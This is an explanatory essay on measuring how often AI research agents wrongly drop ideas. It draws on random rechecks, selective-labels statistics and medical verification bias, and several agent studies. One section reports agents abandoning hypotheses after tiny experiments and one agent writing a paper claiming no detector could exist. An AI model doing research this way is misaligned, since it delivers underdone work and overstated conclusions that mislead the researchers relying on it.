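# Randomly re-investigating rejected research ideas to estimate how often the rejections are wrong

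## What is a wrongly rejected research direction, and why does the ordinary record not show it?

An AI research agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that does some or all of a researcher's work, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and drafting papers. Proposing an idea takes far less work than testing one, so the agent proposes far more ideas than it tests. It typically scores a batch of ideas, pursues the few that score best and drops the rest, some before any experiment and some after a small experiment with disappointing results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that went through about ten ideas for each promising one, and another group reported 21 real advances out of roughly 5,000 ideas.

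Some of the dropped ideas would presumably have worked, but nobody knows how many, because an untested idea has no result. One way to estimate the number is to draw a random sample of the dropped ideas, investigate those again with a larger budget or a different team, and extrapolate from the sample to all the dropped ideas. Survey and medical statisticians have used versions of this method for decades. Before applying it to research, people have to define "wrongful rejection", which can mean several different things.

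### Four kinds of idea

A rejected idea is one the agent proposed and then dropped, either before any test or after a small one. A programme's reject pile is all the ideas it rejected over a stated period. A pursued idea is one that got the programme's normal full budget. Each idea either would or would not meet a stated standard of success if somebody pursued it, whatever the agent decided. Ideas therefore fall into four cells, according to whether they were rejected or pursued and whether they would meet the standard. The numbers below are invented, for a programme that proposed 1,000 ideas and pursued 100.

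| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursued | 20 (known) | 80 (known) | 100 (known) |
| Rejected | 18 (unknown) | 882 (unknown) | 900 (known) |
| Total | 38 (unknown) | 962 (unknown) | 1,000 (known) |

The programme's log contains the whole top row but only the total for the second row. A miss is a rejected idea that would have succeeded, and nothing in the log distinguishes the 18 misses from the 882 ideas that were rightly rejected.

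The table gives two error rates, which have the same numerator but very different denominators. The false omission rate is misses divided by all rejected ideas, which is 18 out of 900, or 2%. (*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) uses the example of an insurance classifier, where this rate is the share of claims passed as legitimate that were fraudulent.) The false-negative rate is misses divided by all the ideas that would have succeeded, pursued or not, which is 18 out of 38, or 47%.

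So the same agent is right about 98% of its rejections and loses nearly half of the good ideas. It isn't a bad judge, either. Its pursued ideas succeed ten times as often as its rejected ones would, and a programme that picked 100 ideas out of a hat would have ended up with about four successes where this one got 20. The trouble is the size of the pile. If S is the number of successes among pursued ideas, R the number of rejected ideas and f the false omission rate, then

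false-negative rate = fR / (S + fR)

and with R at 900 and S at 20, small changes in f move the result a long way. A false omission rate of 0.5% gives a false-negative rate of 18%, and one of 5% gives 69%.

The false omission rate helps someone decide whether re-investigating rejected ideas is worthwhile. If it is 2%, they must re-investigate about 50 ideas for each good one they recover, assuming they recognise it. To find out what share of the good ideas the programme is rejecting, they need the false-negative rate. A report that gives only the more favourable of the two rates is misleading, even if the figure is accurate.

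### Three meanings of "wrongly rejected"

In the narrowest sense, a rejection is wrong if the agent misjudged an idea that would have worked on the budget it would ordinarily have been given. For example, *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) found that several automated novelty checks rejected ideas that other researchers later carried out and that human annotators judged to be new.

A broader definition also includes ideas that would have worked with a larger budget. *Agon* (2026), which describes a large autonomous research system, calls one common route to such rejections "premature abandonment". A first experiment comes back negative, and the agent concludes that the idea is infeasible and stops, although a subtle bug in the code is the more likely explanation. Such a rejection is also wrong in the narrow sense if the normal budget would have been enough to find the bug and rerun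 the experiment.

In the broadest sense, an idea was wrongly rejected if it would have worked after someone reformulated it. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a laboratory in which one agent, acting as principal investigator, rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours. It then chose one of them as a promising starting point and criticised it, a new group of agents rewrote it, and the revision was accepted. The original, as written, was perhaps not wrongly rejected. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* gives a clearer example, in which an AI system tried to detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) by measuring how inconsistent a model's answers were. The detector failed, so the system investigated why, and a conference accepted the resulting paper as a borderline case. If the system had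 dropped the idea after the first experiments, as it well might have, the rejection would have been correct judged by whether the detector works, but wrong judged by whether the idea could lead to a paper.

Each wider meaning roughly contains the narrower one, so the count of misses can only go up as the meaning widens. The widest meaning puts no natural limit on the count, because a determined researcher can turn a great many failed ideas into something publishable. If unlimited reformulation is allowed, the rate depends as much on the skill of the person reformulating the ideas as on the agent's judgement. For most purposes, one of the two narrower meanings is the better choice.

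The larger-budget meaning also changes the top row of the table. If tripling the budget would raise the misses from 18 to 45 and make 10 of the 80 failed pursued ideas succeed, then 75 ideas would succeed in total, and the false-negative rate would be 45/75, or 60%. Leaving the top row unchanged would give 69%, but that compares rejected ideas at one budget with pursued ideas at another.

Whether a rejection counts as wrong also depends on the standard of success. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, had language models propose claims about two benchmarks for which complete tables of results already exist, so any claim, kept or dropped, can be looked up. All four cells (kept or dropped, true or false) are therefore visible, which is rare. On one benchmark, a collection of neural-network designs, a claim counted as true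 if the effect it described went the same way on three image datasets and came to at least 2 percentage points. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 passed. Yang and Shi fixed the threshold before generating any claims and afterwards tried others between 1 and 3 points. Their main result held, but the explanation for it changed. At 2 points, a good part of the improvement came from avoiding false claims, mostly ones that just missed the threshold, while at 1 point nearly all of it came from finding true ones. An idea that yields 1.9 points fails at the 2-point threshold but succeeds at the 1-point threshold. Researchers studying rejected ideas therefore have to fix both their meaning of "wrongly rejected" and their standard of success before they draw the sample. If they wait until the results are in, they can choose whichever pair gives the rate they want.

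### Why the pursued ideas cannot stand in for the rest

The top row of the table, which gives the outcomes of the 100 pursued ideas, is not enough to fill in the bottom row. Consider three programmes that each pursued 100 ideas, of which 20 succeeded, and rejected 900. The first has no misses, and the second has the 18 misses of the example. The third chose its 100 ideas at random, so its rejected ideas are as good as its pursued ones and it has about 180 misses. All three programmes have the same log, which, without further assumptions, is compatible with any false omission rate between 0 and 100% and any false-negative rate between 0 and 98%.

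Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. Their main example was bail. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Lending and hiring work the same way. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, write the decision as D and the true outcome as Y*. The recorded outcome equals Y* when D = 1 and is blank when D = 0. As the data grow, an error rate computed from the recorded cases converges to the error rate given D = 1, which generally differs from the rate for all cases. A programme that logged another ten thousand pursued ideas would therefore know their success rate very precisely but learn nothing new about the ideas it rejected.

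Statistical corrections exist, but each needs an assumption that is hard to justify here. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studied a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where out-of-home placements were recorded only for the calls that staff chose to investigate. If staff always screen out a certain kind of call, a model can only extrapolate to calls of that kind. The paper proposes recording rejections as correct where experts consistently reject. That may be reasonable for a hotline with experienced workers, but here it assumes what we are trying to find out, which is whether the rejections are right. An agent that always rejects a class of ideas might be right every time or might be repeating the same mistake, and the paper leaves consistent error from shared misconceptions to future work.

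Chen and colleagues instead use disagreement between judges. Some judges are more lenient than others, so if courts assign defendants to judges at random, defendants whom one judge detained can be compared with similar defendants whom another released. A research programme could likewise assign its ideas at random to strict and lenient screeners. This would narrow the range of possible answers, but it yields an exact figure only under an extra condition on how leniency and outcomes vary together, which Chen and colleagues call overly strong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly concludes that the data give a range when the decision-maker may have used unrecorded information. A single number requires assuming that the recorded information explains the selection and that every kind of case had some chance of selection.

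Extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones can fail badly. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained models on electrocardiograms to predict a proxy for acute coronary syndrome, which doctors confirm by an invasive test that they order for only some patients. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance, among untested patients. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because untested patients had no diagnosis and the researchers used serious heart events within 30 days instead. Their explanation is still persuasive, and a simulation supports it. Doctors test a patient with a normal electrocardiogram mostly when something else looks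 alarming, so among tested patients a normal electrocardiogram can go with disease, and the models learn that association.

Idea scores could mislead in the same way. If a programme pursues low-scoring ideas only when there is another strong reason to believe in them, the low-scoring ideas it pursues will do well. The programme might then conclude that its scores are worthless, or even that lower-scoring ideas are better, although the scores are accurate for the ideas it rejected.

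### The same problem in medical testing

In medicine, this problem is called verification bias, and it arises when the result of an initial test influences who gets the definitive one. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) analyzes a dataset of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them went on to have angiography, the invasive procedure that gives a definitive diagnosis. Of those 471, 200 had the disease, and the scan had flagged 195 of the 200, an apparent false-negative rate of 2.5%.

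But doctors had referred 427 of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan for further testing, and just 44 of the 1,265 with a negative one. Five of those 44 turned out to be ill. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the first correction for this selective testing, which in its simplest form scales the results for each group up to the group's full size. If five in 44 of all the patients with negative scans were ill, the scan missed about 144 ill patients and caught about 650. The false-negative rate is then 18%, about seven times the naive figure.

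A research log is a more extreme case than the heart data. If no rejected idea gets a proper test, the naive false-negative rate is zero, however badly the agent chose.

The 18% also depends on the 44 patients resembling the other 1,221 with negative scans. Doctors picked the 44, possibly because something besides the scan worried them, and in that case the 44 were sicker than the rest and 18% is too high. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the rate of disease among verified negatives (the medical counterpart of the false omission rate) is unbiased if patients are chosen for the definitive test by the test result alone, but biased if other information about them also plays a part. The same problem would arise if a research lead looked through the reject pile and revived whatever seemed promising. That may be a good way to find ideas, but the success rate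 of the revived ideas would not be the success rate of the whole pile.

Wrongful rejections also lack a corrective that wrongful acceptances have. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) observes that in most fields, later research or the behaviour of real systems often exposes a mistake that one experiment let through. This happens because people build on accepted results, but nobody builds on a dropped idea, and a research programme may even stop it from being proposed again. In the quantum-spin laboratory, a manager agent listed the ideas that kept getting rejected and told the proposing agents to avoid them. This was sensible, since the proposers had been repeating themselves and afterwards found new directions. But if one of the listed ideas had been wrongly rejected, the list would have removed its best chance of being reconsidered. Outsiders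 are often even less able to discover a wrongful rejection. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that only 38% of 24 runnable systems release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run, though developers may keep fuller logs in private.

### Drawing rejected ideas by lot

The remedy is to choose at random which rejected ideas to re-investigate. The programme lists its rejected ideas, gives each a known, non-zero chance of selection (its inclusion probability), and draws a sample. Each drawn idea then gets a recheck, which is a new investigation with more budget, a different team, or both. Because selection does not depend on why the agent rejected an idea, the drawn ideas differ from the others only by chance. This design guarantees two conditions that the statistical repairs had to assume: no hidden factor links selection to the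 outcome, and every kind of case has some chance of selection.

Each miss found in the sample counts as 1/p misses, where p is the probability that the idea was included. If every idea had a one-in-ten chance, each miss found counts as ten. Adding these up estimates the number of misses in the whole pile. Dividing that estimate by the size of the pile gives the false omission rate, and dividing it by the estimated misses plus the known successes gives the false-negative rate. These estimates depend on the recheck getting the right answer, which random selection does not ensure.

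Each part of the method is old. Jerzy Neyman published a theory of double sampling in 1938, his last contribution to survey sampling according to *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations*. Double sampling takes an easy measurement on a large sample and a more demanding one on a smaller sample drawn from it. Here, the agent's score is the easy measurement and the recheck is the demanding one. A closer ancestor may be the 1946 work of Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, which *Sample survey theory and methods* places among the early treatments of non-response. They sent a survey by post to everybody in the sample, then sent interviewers to a random subsample of the people who had not replied. Those people resemble the rejected ideas in that their number was known but their answers were not. Begg and Greenes made the connection to errors of judgement by showing how to recover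 a test's true error rates when only some of its results have been verified.

Nobody appears to have published an explicit proposal to randomly recheck the ideas that AI research agents reject. The literature on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would be the natural place for one, because researchers in the field worry a good deal about how humans could check research done by AIs. Bowkis and colleagues write mostly about errors in the research that agents produce, but they mention in a footnote that human judgement about which directions are worth pursuing is systematically flawed. They suggest measuring agents against completed projects with known results, and do not suggest sampling the directions that agents drop. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes between evaluating a piece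 of research and evaluating the process that produced it. Random rechecks would evaluate the process, since they test how an agent chooses directions.

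## How often are AI research agents known to reject ideas that would have worked?

No one appears to have published a false omission rate or false-negative rate for any AI research agent, but there is some indirect evidence. The developers of two systems ran some ideas without the systems' usual selection step. Other researchers studied why ideas failed when an agent tested them, or how well language models and human experts can judge an idea before anybody tries it. The results give good reason to distrust a rejection that follows one small failed experiment, but the rate of wrong rejections among untested ideas remains almost completely unknown.

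### Ideas run without selection

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, describe a system that worked for about a month on three problems: detecting text written by AI, finding out which agent in a group of AI agents caused a failure, and making a language model generate text faster. For each problem it started from a good published method and tried to beat it on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems. In each round the system proposes a batch of new ideas. A language model acting as a reviewer then gives every idea three scores from 0 to 100, for usefulness (u), quality (q) and exploration value (e), which is roughly how much the system might learn by trying it. The system combines them as

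priority = w₁u + w₂q + κe

where w₁, w₂ and κ are weights that the developers set. The idea with the highest priority goes to a coding agent, which implements it and runs the experiment. An idea counts as an advance if it beats the existing method.

| Problem | Ideas | Tested | Never tested | Advances | Advances per 100 tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI text | 2,472 | 600 | 1,872 | 7 | 1.2 |
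| Attributing failures | 1,077 | 196 | 881 | 12 | 6.1 |
| Faster generation | 1,330 | 312 | 1,018 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 4,879 | 1,108 | 3,771 | 21 | 1.9 |

The conference version of *DeepScientist*, presented at ICLR in 2026, repeats the rounded totals of 5,000 ideas and 1,100 tests. The project used over 20,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is an hour on one of the processors that run such models), and Weng and colleagues estimate that testing every idea would have taken more than 100,000.

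Most of the 3,771 untested ideas were rejected for reasons other than a reviewer finding them bad. As the formula is written, the system picks the idea with the highest total in the newest batch, so a good idea can lose because a better one was in the same batch. The exploration term gives uncertain ideas a better chance, but selection is still not random. Ideas with low totals are never tested, so the tested ideas are not representative of the rest.

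Weng and colleagues did, however, run a comparison without the selection step. They tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each problem and report a success rate of "effectively zero", against roughly 1 to 3% with selection. This may be the closest anyone has come to a random recheck of an AI agent's rejected ideas. It is good evidence that the scores help, but it has several weaknesses as an estimate of how many advances the system missed.

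First, Weng and colleagues do not report whether they drew from all the ideas or only from the untested ones. If they drew from all of them, the true success rate cannot be zero, because 21 of the 4,879 ideas are known to work. A draw of 100 per problem would include one or two of those 21 on average, but it would include none about one time in five, so a result of zero would be unsurprising and only weak evidence about the untested ideas. If they drew only from the untested ideas, the result directly estimates the false omission rate. But zero successes in 300 is still compatible with a true rate just under 1%, which would mean up to 37 missed advances, compared with the 21 found.

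The comparison also seems to have used the same coding agent and a similar budget to the main run, so an idea that needed a more careful implementation would have failed again. At best, it estimates only how often rejected ideas would have worked on the normal budget.

The standard of success also changed during the project. Once the system had found a better way to detect AI text, it treated that method as the new one to beat and looked for its limitations. An idea from the first week might have beaten the original method but lost to the later one, so whether the system missed anything by dropping it depends on which method it is compared with. The random test is not described in enough detail to tell which comparison Weng and colleagues used.

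### Working backwards from an unfiltered sample

If a programme runs a random sample of all its ideas, whether or not it would have chosen them, simple algebra gives the false omission rate. Let a be the share of ideas that the programme pursues, s the success rate among those, and u the success rate in the unfiltered sample. The unfiltered rate is an average of the rates for pursued and rejected ideas, weighted by their shares:

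u = a·s + (1 − a)·f

so the false omission rate is

f = (u − a·s) / (1 − a)

*CODESCIENTIST* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to all three inputs. Its system combines ideas from research papers with ready-made pieces of code, and was used to study AI agents in simulated environments. It generated about 2,000 ideas. A human expert went through a sample of these until finding 50 that looked feasible and reasonably different from one another, and commented briefly on each. The system tried each of the 50 five times and flagged 19 as having interesting results. Outside reviewers thought 13 of the 19 were at least minimally sound and new. One of the developers then read the code, reran the experiments with more data, and rejected 7 of the 13. That left 6 discoveries, or 12% of the 50 ideas tried.

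In a separate pilot, Jansen and colleagues let the system generate and run 100 ideas with no human input. Two of them led to results that passed an internal review.

Putting in a = 50/2,000 = 2.5%, s = 12% and u = 2% gives

f = (0.02 − 0.025 × 0.12) / 0.975 ≈ 1.7%

That is about 34 misses among the 1,950 ideas the expert did not choose. The programme made 6 discoveries, so the implied false-negative rate is 34/40, or 85%. This rate is startlingly high, but it isn't reliable enough to quote.

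The estimate rests almost entirely on the two successes in the pilot. When a programme pursues only 2.5% of its ideas, the pursued ideas hardly affect the average, so f is nearly the same as u whatever s is. A standard 95% confidence interval for 2 successes in 100 runs from about 0.2% to 7%. At the bottom of that range, the 2,000 ideas would contain about 5 successes, fewer than the 6 already found, so there would be no misses. At the top, there would be about 135 misses and a false-negative rate of 96%, so the pilot hardly narrows the answer.

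The two groups of ideas are also not comparable. The pilot used an early version of the system, and its two successes faced only an internal review, while the other six also had to satisfy outside reviewers. The expert's comments may have helped too. When Jansen and colleagues reran the 50 ideas without the comments, the system made 4 of the 6 discoveries again, though they note that its results vary so much from run to run that it could have missed the other two by chance.

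The reject pile also mixes ideas that the expert saw and turned down with ideas that the expert never reached, so even an accurate f would not measure the expert's judgement. Most of the 2,000 ideas were near copies or mechanical variations of each other, such as applying a known method to another benchmark, so 34 misses might amount to only a few separate discoveries. Jansen and colleagues decline to estimate what proportion of all the system's ideas would lead to discoveries, because they had run only the ones that looked best.

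In the same formula, DeepScientist has an a of 23% and an s of 1.9%, so the pursued ideas alone contribute 0.43 percentage points to u. Subtracting that contribution from the unfiltered success rate, which is reported as "effectively zero", would be meaningful only if the rate were known to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

### Ideas that failed a bad test

Ideas that failed when tested often hadn't had a fair test, although they have been counted as fair failures so far. Three researchers examined a sample of 300 failed trials from DeepScientist and found that about 60% had stopped early because of implementation errors. Nearly all the rest ran properly but gave no improvement or made things worse.

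If that share holds for all 1,087 failed trials, about 650 of the ideas the system tried were never properly tested. The other 456 or so produced all 21 advances, a success rate of 4.6%. If coding errors were equally likely for good and bad ideas, the 650 would have contained about 30 more advances, more than the system found. That assumption is doubtful, because complicated ideas are probably harder to code and may be better or worse than simple ones. But the calculation shows that a programme could miss more good ideas because of its own bugs than it finds.

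It also shows how easily a rejected idea can be misclassified as a pursued one. In a log, a crashed experiment looks like a pursued idea that failed, which would put it in the top row of the earlier table, where the outcomes are supposed to be known. But a crash doesn't show whether the idea works, so an estimate of misses should count the idea as rejected. By that count, more than 90% of DeepScientist's ideas never had an informative test.

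Jansen and colleagues found a similar problem. Of their 250 experimental runs, 59% did not finish successfully, mostly because the system ran out of debugging attempts or time. The system also often wrote different code from the same plan. One failed run is therefore weak evidence against an idea, which is why they ran each idea five times.

A finished experiment can miss a good idea too. The average run cost about $4 and took a little over two hours, and it used so few samples that Jansen and colleagues expect it to have detected only the largest effects. Small samples can also produce false positives. Three of the 19 flagged results disappeared when the developers repeated the experiments with more data, so a small experiment that seems to rescue a rejected idea may also be wrong.

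Coding errors may become less important as models improve. DeepScientist relied on models from 2025 and CodeScientist mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a much later model, Claude Opus 4.8. They found that it could do all the engineering in a research project without help but still abandoned ideas too early.

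Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers. They gave an agent each question, six days and $3,000 worth of model use, then asked the original researchers to grade the paper it produced. The researchers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and noticed that these resembled their own early approaches. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data.

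In the first project, on the personas that language models can adopt, the agent planned to compare three methods over roughly 36 to 48 hours. It tried one, got mildly positive results, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. In the second, the agent had to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed in character. It tried six approaches, dismissed them all within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the researchers whose question it was, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A repeat of the second project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the whole budget but again relied on experiments that were too small.

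This is the clearest published description of premature abandonment, but it doesn't show how often agents reject ideas that would have worked, because nobody went back and tested the dropped hypotheses properly. The hypotheses were sensible, since they resembled the researchers' early approaches, but researchers also abandon early approaches, often rightly. The set-up may also have encouraged negative results, because the agents had to submit a paper and had no option to report finding nothing. Two questions and a handful of runs are also too few to estimate a rate. The study does establish that an agent with ample time and money can still reject an idea on evidence that a competent researcher would consider inadequate, so a larger budget doesn't guarantee a fairer test.

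### How well can anyone judge an untested idea?

Most rejected ideas never reach an experiment, so the number of good ideas missed depends heavily on how good the judge is. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had a reviewing step that criticised their drafts and never recommended acceptance over many rounds of revision. Both papers were poor, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. To distinguish a discerning reviewer from one that rejects everything, it must be tested on good ideas as well as bad ones.

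Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled such a collection in *SoundnessBench*. They used a language model to extract the hypothesis and planned experiments, but not the results, from papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026. They kept papers whose reviewers broadly agreed about soundness, meaning whether the experiments could properly test the hypothesis, and discarded those with middling scores. This left 641 proposals with high soundness scores and 458 with low ones. They then asked 12 language models to classify each proposal as sound or unsound.

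With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. An agent that filtered proposals with the stricter prompt would avoid much wasted work but reject nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals.

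On average, the stricter prompt made the models reject more proposals without making them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals was about 18 percentage points under the original prompt and 16 under the strict one. Pooling the 12 models, 53% of the proposals rejected under the strict prompt were sound. This is only slightly better than rejecting at random, since 58% of the whole collection was sound. Individual models differed widely, however. GPT-5.4 went from approving 75% of the sound proposals to approving none, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved, still approving 66% of the sound proposals and cutting its approval rate for unsound ones from 72% to 28%.

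That 53% is not a good estimate of the false omission rate for AI research agents, because more than half of the proposals in the collection were sound, which is unlikely to be true of an agent's raw ideas. Suppose that only 5% of an agent's ideas are sound and that the models judge them equally well. About 4% of the ideas rejected under the strict prompt would then be sound, and about 1.6% of those rejected under the ordinary prompt. The models would still reject 64% of the sound ideas under the strict prompt and 8% under the ordinary one. This false-negative rate can carry over from a benchmark to a research programme if the ideas are of a similar kind, but the false omission rate also depends on what share of the ideas are sound.

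The labels are a more serious limitation, because they record what reviewers thought after seeing the complete papers, including the results. Ho and colleagues dealt with part of this by asking 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The pattern was the same, with the models approving about 91% of the sound proposals under the ordinary prompt and about a third under the strict one. But these labels are still opinions about soundness, which doesn't determine whether an idea would work, since a sound experiment can test a false hypothesis and a good idea can come with a badly designed experiment. So the study measures how often models reject proposals that experts approve of, but not how many of those proposals would have worked.

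Answering this question requires someone to carry out the ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 experienced researchers carry out ideas about how to prompt language models. An AI system had generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Each researcher named some preferred topics, and Si and colleagues assigned them an idea from those topics at random so that they could not pick the ideas they liked best. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and were not allowed to change the central method. Other experts, who did not know where the ideas had come from, reviewed the finished projects.

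Before anyone had carried them out, the AI ideas got an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10, and the human ideas got 4.6. Afterwards the averages were 3.4 and 4.0. The drop in the AI ideas' average received most of the attention, but it has little to do with wrongful rejection. If every AI idea had lost exactly two points, an agent that picked the top scorers would still have picked the best ideas.

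Si and colleagues found only weak correlations between ideas' earlier and later scores in most cases, so a low early score was weak grounds for rejecting an idea. For the AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. If scores are unrelated to results, choosing ideas by score is no better than choosing at random, and a programme that pursued a tenth of its ideas would miss about nine-tenths of the good ones.

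The 24 AI ideas are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a correlation in a sample of that size can easily be wrong by 0.4 in either direction. Reviewers also disagree with one another, which weakens the measured correlation even if the underlying one is strong. The two sets of reviewers also judged partly different things. Many of those who saw only the idea assumed that the method would work and asked whether it would then be interesting, while those who saw the finished project could look at the results. For six of the AI ideas, the researchers replaced a planned human-participant study with an automatic evaluation, which removed part of what had made at least one of them exciting. Si and colleagues found that AI ideas still lost significantly more than human ones when they left those six out.

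These results seem to conflict with those of Weng and colleagues, who found that selection by score made a large difference. Both could be right, because DeepScientist's random draw came from thousands of raw ideas, many of them presumably hopeless, and hopeless ideas may be fairly easy to recognise. Si and colleagues used a small set of ideas that people had already scoped so that one researcher could finish them in three months. These ideas all looked feasible, which likely made them harder to rank. If so, wrongful rejections would be rare among the lowest-scoring ideas and much more common among those that came close to selection, but neither study tested this directly.

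### When a rejection becomes a rule

A rejection in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* could affect a whole family of ideas, whereas in the studies above it affects only one. As described earlier, an agent acting as the laboratory's principal investigator turned down 75 proposals before it accepted a revised version of one of them. It rejected them without any experiments, saying that a result was already known, that the logic was faulty, that the question was not important enough, or that nobody could test it with the available equipment.

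The surviving proposal originally relied on an approximation, which the revision replaced with a full treatment. The principal investigator then used the revision to prove that L² + 1 calibration measurements are needed to predict how a group of quantum spins responds to sequences of up to L microwave pulses. A later experiment supported the predictions. The laboratory's main result therefore grew out of a rejected proposal. However, one in 75 is not a miss rate, because the principal investigator chose that proposal for its promise rather than at random.

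The manager agent's list of ideas to avoid made other rejections harder to reverse. The manager wrote it after 12 rounds in a row without an acceptance. The list banned recurring mechanisms that had accounted for 52 of the 56 new proposals up to then. The next nine proposals covered seven directions that were new to the laboratory.

But the laboratory banned mechanisms after judging only particular proposals. A proposal can fail because it claims too much or lacks a good test, and another agent might have fixed either fault in a new proposal if the mechanism had not been banned. Agents could still revise old proposals, because they worked from the existing text, but only those the laboratory chose to send back. The laboratory also told its proposers to avoid mechanisms from earlier projects, so a ban of this kind can outlast the project that produced it.

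The figure of 52 out of 56 also matters for estimating how often such an agent is wrong. Most of the 75 rejections repeated a verdict on a few recurring ideas, so they were not 75 separate judgements. If the principal investigator was right about those ideas, it was probably right about most of the rejections, but a mistake about one common idea would make many of them wrong for the same reason.

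## What did other fields find when they checked what they had rejected?

Doctors, lawyers, lenders and drug researchers also reject cases without learning whether they were right to, and in each field somebody has gone back to check. The best checks chose rejected cases at random or tried to examine all of them (tax authorities also audit randomly chosen returns). Journals and research funders have mostly just looked up what happened to the papers and applicants they rejected, which is easier. The error rates from these fields don't carry over to AI research agents, because the cases and the judges are too different. But the people who ran the checks faced several problems that anyone rechecking research ideas would also face.

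### Biopsies after normal blood tests

A PSA test measures prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood that tends to rise with prostate cancer. Twenty years ago, doctors generally treated a reading of up to 4.0 nanograms per millilitre as normal and saw no need for a biopsy, in which they remove small pieces of tissue and check them for cancer. As with the heart scans described earlier, few people with a normal result got the definitive test, so nobody knew how many cancers were missed.

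The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial supplied the missing biopsies. It enrolled 18,882 men to test whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer, and gave 9,459 of them a placebo. The men on placebo had a PSA test and a rectal examination every year for seven years, and the trial then offered them a biopsy regardless of their results. In 2004, Ian Thompson and colleagues reported on the 2,950 of these men who had the biopsy and had never had a PSA reading above 4.0 or an abnormal examination. They found cancer in 449 of them, or 15.2%.

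That is a high false omission rate for a result that doctors called normal. But only 67 of the 449 cancers were high-grade, meaning that the cells looked abnormal enough to suggest a more aggressive disease. The false omission rate for high-grade cancer is 2.3%. A doctor would have to biopsy about 44 men with normal results to find one more high-grade cancer, compared with about 7 to find one more cancer of any grade.

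Doctors disagreed about which figure mattered. Zepf's *Tips from Other Journals* summarises an editorial on the results. The editorialist was not surprised by the 15% figure, because autopsy studies had already shown how common prostate cancer is, and also wrote that cancers in men with low PSA readings are less likely to matter clinically and that finding them early may not help. Thompson said in a press release from NIH, the US government's medical research agency, that doctors needed something beyond a cancer's grade to predict whether it requires treatment.

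A recheck may likewise show that a dropped research idea beats the existing method, but by so little that nobody would have used it. Researchers can also report the miss rate at a stricter standard, as the trial did, if they record the size of each improvement and not just whether there was one.

The trial also shows how misses can concentrate near the cut-off. Biopsies found cancer in 6.6% of men with PSA readings up to 0.5, and the rate rose steadily with the reading, to 26.9% of men with readings between 3.1 and 4.0. Over the same range, the share of those cancers that were high-grade doubled from 12.5% to 25%, so the proportion of all men with a high-grade cancer rose from about 0.8% to 6.7%. The previous section suggested a similar pattern for research ideas, but it would hold only if an agent's scores are informative, as PSA readings are.

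The 2,950 men were not a random sample of men with normal tests. According to HospiMedica's *Men with Low PSA Levels May have Prostate Cancer* (2004), the trial admitted only men aged 55 or over who had a normal examination and an initial PSA of 3 or less. The men then had to pass the yearly tests and agree to a biopsy at the end. The cancer rate among men who pass a single test could be higher, since they have had fewer chances to fail, or lower if they are younger. But the trial avoided the main bias in the heart-scan data, because doctors did not choose whom to biopsy.

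### Discarded documents in lawsuits

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other side asks for. A company may hold hundreds of thousands of emails, so its lawyers read only those picked out by keyword searches or by software that predicts relevance. To check the rest, they run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents. The elusion rate, or false omission rate, is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Lawyers also use the term recall for the share of all relevant documents that the search found, which is one minus the false-negative rate.

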